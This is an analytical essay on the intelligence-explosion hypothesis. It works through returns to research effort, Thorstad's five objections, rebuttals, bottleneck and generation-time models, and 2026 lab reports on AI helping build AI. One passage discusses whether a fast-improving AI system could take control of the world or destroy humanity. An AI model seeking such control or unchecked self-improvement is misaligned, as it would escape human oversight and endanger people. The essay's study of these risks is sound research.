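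An explosion is possible even when ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.7 and φ is 0.5, each doubling of A raises the effort needed to keep up the same percentage growth by 64 per cent, but it also doubles the number of artificial researchers, so growth speeds up. If λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.3, each doubling raises the required effort by 164 per cent, which is more than a doubling of researchers can supply, so growth slows.

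Researchers often combine the two exponents into a single number, λ/(1 − φ), which they call the returns to research effort. Growth accelerates when this number is above 1. It is 1.4 in the first example and 0.7 in the second.

### The growth claim Thorstad attacks

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thought critics had spent too much time on whether "intelligence" is a coherent idea or whether machines could reach the human level. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he accepts for the sake of argument that it is and they could, and disputes the growth assumptions. The abstract of his 2022 working paper called these assumptions "scientifically implausible", while the version that *Philosophical Studies* published in 2024 calls them "undersupported". The second claim is easier to prove because it requires only that advocates have not made their case. But Thorstad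 also writes in the published paper that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", and a lack of evidence for the hypothesis is not enough to show that.

Thorstad divides the hypothesis into three parts, based on the 2012 volume edited by Eden and others: a quantity, a period in which it grows at an accelerating rate, and a resulting break in human history. He takes the quantity to be the general intelligence of self-improving machines. He points out that exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, the same rise would take 20 years.

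Thorstad says that most advocates have in mind growth faster than exponential, usually hyperbolic. In the model in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad adds that the growth has to last until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This account fits Bostrom well but is less true of Chalmers, who allowed decades for each step and, as Thorstad acknowledges, modelled the explosion with exponential growth.

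### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. He argues that claims of explosive growth have a low initial probability and so need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study took the same view, but their opponents did not accept that the initial probability was low. The argument therefore persuades mainly people who already find explosive growth surprising, and Thorstad's case depends mostly on his other four reasons.

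Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved for each billion dollars of research fell from more than forty to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep chips improving at the pace of Moore's law rose eighteenfold. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make whether humans or machines attempt them.

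Putting the numbers into the equation shows that the example is weaker than it seems. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the transistors on a chip by about three million. Research effort rose eighteenfold over those roughly 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, research effort would have grown far faster than needed. On these figures, the returns to research effort were about 5.

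A reader commenting on Riley Harris's summary of the paper made the general point that economic models can produce hyperbolic growth despite strong diminishing returns. Another commenter replied that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive and offered them as one of five reasons to demand a strong argument. That is fair to the paper, but diminishing returns are compatible with returns of 5, so they don't add much to the case for demanding one.

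Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Factories, mines and power stations are likely to be among the slow parts. This is a strong objection to unlimited growth but a much weaker one to a large acceleration, since a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year.

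The fourth reason is physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These constraints affect hardware more than software. Physical limits also mean that growth must stop somewhere, but they don't establish how far away that point is. Modis faced the same difficulty with his levelling curves.

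Thorstad's last reason is the most important, because it challenges the step from A to R. He argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration.

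Whether growth looks exponential also depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invited advocates to name a plausible measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and said nobody had done so. METR's measure of task length, which has doubled repeatedly, is now a good candidate. But it covers a limited range of work, and developers also spent far more on computing over the same period.

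### The case against Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but did not design a computer. Both objections succeed, leaving the thesis without evidence, but they do not show that it is false.

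Bostrom wrote that the rate of improvement in intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the quality and amount of design effort, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. An explosion requires high optimisation power while recalcitrance stays low.

Thorstad sorts Bostrom's reasons into three groups. The first consists of plausible improvements that fall far short of superintelligence. For example, engineers could make the first emulated brain run faster or train a system on the whole Library of Congress. But humanity already has the Library of Congress, which, Thorstad remarks, "has only taken us so far". The second group restates the hope for superintelligence, as when Bostrom suggests that only a single clever insight might be missing.

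The third is an appeal to history. Bostrom assumed that machines had doubled in capacity every 18 months while people applied roughly constant effort, which would make recalcitrance inversely proportional to intelligence. If the machines then supply the effort themselves, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of intelligence, and growth is hyperbolic. Thorstad answers that the effort actually rose eighteenfold, and that the corrected history would not support even exponential growth.

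He is right about the effort, but that correction alone is not enough to establish his conclusion. Recalcitrance is the effort per unit, and doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 adds a thousand times as many units as doubling from 1 to 2. If the later doubling takes only slightly more effort, each unit takes much less. Putting the eighteenfold rise into Bostrom's model lowers the exponent from 2 to about 1.8, and growth is still explosive.

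Thorstad's conclusion also requires his claim that intelligence lags far behind hardware. If every doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, growth eventually slows even when the machines do all the work. His case against Bostrom therefore depends heavily on the fifth reason. A defender can try to avoid that reason by appealing to the number of artificial researchers instead of their intelligence, since a computer that is twice as powerful can run twice as many copies of a researcher, even if none becomes cleverer.

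### Weak and strong versions

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher, and Tom Davidson of Forethought used this approach in their 2025 reply, *Rebooting the Singularity*. Davidson had commented on earlier drafts of Thorstad's argument. He and Kirk-Giannini take the singularity hypothesis to be that a period of rapid technological progress will begin once AI systems can contribute to AI research. They distinguish a strong version, which makes ambitious growth assumptions like those Thorstad attacks, from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is supported by much better arguments, faces weaker objections, and is nearly as worrying for anyone concerned with AI safety.

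Thorstad had given reasons to disagree with the last point. If powerful AI arrives more slowly, rival projects and governments have more time to respond, so a single system is less likely to take control of the world. A less powerful system would also find it harder to destroy humanity. And if the danger is far off, later generations will know more and have more money to spend on reducing it.

How much these reasons count depends on how fast AI would improve in the weak version. If AI took fifty years to go from the human level to well beyond it, all three would be persuasive. If it fitted ten years of progress into one, governments would have one year to pass laws they might otherwise have debated for ten, and it would matter little to them whether growth was technically hyperbolic.

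In an October 2025 interview on Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad rejected this kind of reply without naming anyone who had made it. He said the weak claim, as people put it to him, drops both the accelerating growth and the machines orders of magnitude beyond people. He called it "an entirely different claim" that needs its own discussion, and complained that its defenders cite no earlier source for the definition. In his view, everyone had agreed until very recently on what a singularity hypothesis is.

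He is right that showing that the weak version is plausible does not make the strong one plausible, and that Bostrom did make the strong claim. But the agreement he remembers did not exist. Yudkowsky separated modest from ambitious claims in 2007, and one of the nine meanings Sandberg listed in 2010 was the emergence of superintelligence at any speed. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) also uses the words "weak" and "strong", although its weak singularity means only that machines become more intelligent than people.

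### Are two copies as good as two researchers?

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson kept the strong version. They built a mathematical model of the conditions for explosive growth and compared it with evidence from machine learning. By default, the model assumes that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective computing power, which is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

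A reader of the draft challenged this assumption, arguing that copies of one system are identical, whereas each new human researcher brings different training and ideas. Asking five copies of a chatbot for research ideas does not make the final ideas five times as good.

Kirk-Giannini replied with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. A company hires the best engineers first, so it has to accept less able ones as it grows, but if it could duplicate Ava, every copy would be as able as she is and could later learn different things. The reader accepted that a few copies might help roughly in proportion to their number but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots.

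Both points can be true at different scales. The equation can represent the reader's worry with a lower λ if copies duplicate one another's work, or with R growing more slowly than A if doubling A does not double the useful supply of researchers. If R grows only as the square root of A, with λ at 0.7 and φ at 0.5, the exponent falls from 1.2 to 0.85 and the explosion disappears.

The evidence on returns to research effort does not settle the dispute either. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson drew on work by Ege Erdil and others, who compared growth in research effort with the resulting efficiency gains in several areas of software. For linear programming, a standard method of allocating resources, the 90 per cent interval for the returns ran from 0.82 to 2.42, which is consistent with both slowing and explosive growth. The draft had put the lower end at 0.082, and Kirk-Giannini corrected the error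 when the same reader pointed it out.

Google DeepMind's safety researchers reached a similar conclusion in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They called the evidence mixed but found some that returns in software could plausibly be high enough for hyperbolic growth. Their reading is more favourable than Thorstad's, but the evidence they found is still far weaker than what he asks for.

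### Experiments, tasks and generations

Newer models divide research effort into parts, which helps to show where an explosion might fail. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) divides it into two inputs, thinking and the computing power used for research. The outcome depends on how easily one can replace the other. If they are good substitutes, a growing population of AI researchers can make up for a fixed stock of computers, but if they are poor substitutes, research effort reaches a ceiling. In one simple case, with equal starting amounts of both inputs and equal weight on each, even an unlimited number of researchers can only double research effort. With such a ceiling, growth would explode only if φ were above 1, which means that ideas would have to get easier to find.

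This is a measurable form of Thorstad's bottleneck. Ten thousand artificial researchers may think of ten thousand experiments a day, but if the company's computers can run only fifty, most of the ideas will have to wait. Better judgment about which fifty to run would help, and so would smaller experiments, so research labor can substitute for computing power to some extent, and the question is how much.

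In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI objects that the standard equation lets quantity replace quality. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the research output that a given amount of computing yields on tasks AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do.

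Explosive growth requires both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit growth, and if only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks. Each has its own returns to research effort, and the lower of the two returns determines whether growth accelerates.

In the model, Thorstad's limit depends heavily on how well some tasks can substitute for others. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and no task can make up for another, unlimited AI labour raises research output at most tenfold, which is Thorstad's figure. Tadepalli instead uses an estimate that allows some substitution, which raises the ceiling to about 370-fold. People can concentrate on the remaining tasks, while abundant AI work on the others partly compensates.

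Using recent data, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The efficiency estimate is barely above the threshold. Tadepalli also ran the model many times with sampled values for the uncertain inputs, and 49 per cent of the runs produced an explosion.

The model covers only the computers that run AI researchers. It leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could prevent an explosion that it predicts, so 49 per cent is not the overall chance of an intelligence explosion. The capability estimate also uses METR's task lengths, which may overstate AI systems' abilities because the tasks are tidier than ordinary work. But a somewhat lower capability figure would change the result little, because efficiency was the limiting factor in 80 per cent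 of the runs.

The most useful result is that better data on the rate of efficiency progress would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on all the other inputs combined. No explosion occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest progress, while 85 per cent of the runs in the fastest fifth had one. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten, and a developer's records could help to measure it.

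### How long one round takes

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but in practice a company has to design, train and test one system before that system can help with the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it changes the mathematics.

Suppose each round adds the square of A to A. In the continuous version, A starts at 1 and becomes infinite at t = 1. In rounds of fixed length, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442, but it remains finite after any finite number of rounds. Ord proves that A can become infinite on a particular date only if the rounds shrink quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. If they do, each round could add just 1 and A would still become infinite. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds could become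 arbitrarily short.

This supports Thorstad's objection to literal hyperbolic growth but makes the objection less important. If each round took six months, the series above would pass three million after two and a half years. Ord expects a strong feedback loop to normally produce growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. An advocate of the singularity can therefore give up the claim that growth becomes infinite and keep nearly everything else, but cannot assume large gains in every round, since those still depend on the returns to research effort.

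Ord also observes that most of these models describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. When A stands for efficiency, the same computers do ever more work at roughly the same level of ability. He regards this as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Nobody has yet modelled that possibility well, and Sandberg made almost the same complaint in 2010.

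### What the laboratories reported in 2026

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the company's progress in AI. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

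This evidence suggests that R still responded only weakly to A, because AI had taken over one task while people remained necessary for most of the work around it. If writing code took 30 per cent of the time in a project and AI reduced that to nothing, the whole project would go only about 1.4 times as fast. The report offers much less evidence about λ and φ, since the feedback loop that would test them had not yet closed. AI could even have contributed to progress while the index held steady, if ideas were getting harder to find and progress would otherwise have slowed. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited more computing power and organisational investment, which came from outside the loop.

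A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark concerns the same link between A and R. The two statements could both be true if AI did much of the work but mostly offset growing difficulty, or if its contribution grew during the autumn. To choose between these explanations, outsiders would need to know how long the same improvements would have taken without AI.

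Two days earlier, Erdil had given his own estimates in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation was 2040. The 2040 date estimates when R will stop depending on people. The 20 per cent also depends on the returns to research effort, because an explosion before 2029 needs both early automation and returns that stay above 1 for long enough. Tadepalli's 49 per cent has no deadline, so it does not conflict with Erdil's 20 per cent, and someone could accept it and still expect people to remain necessary to AI research until 2040.
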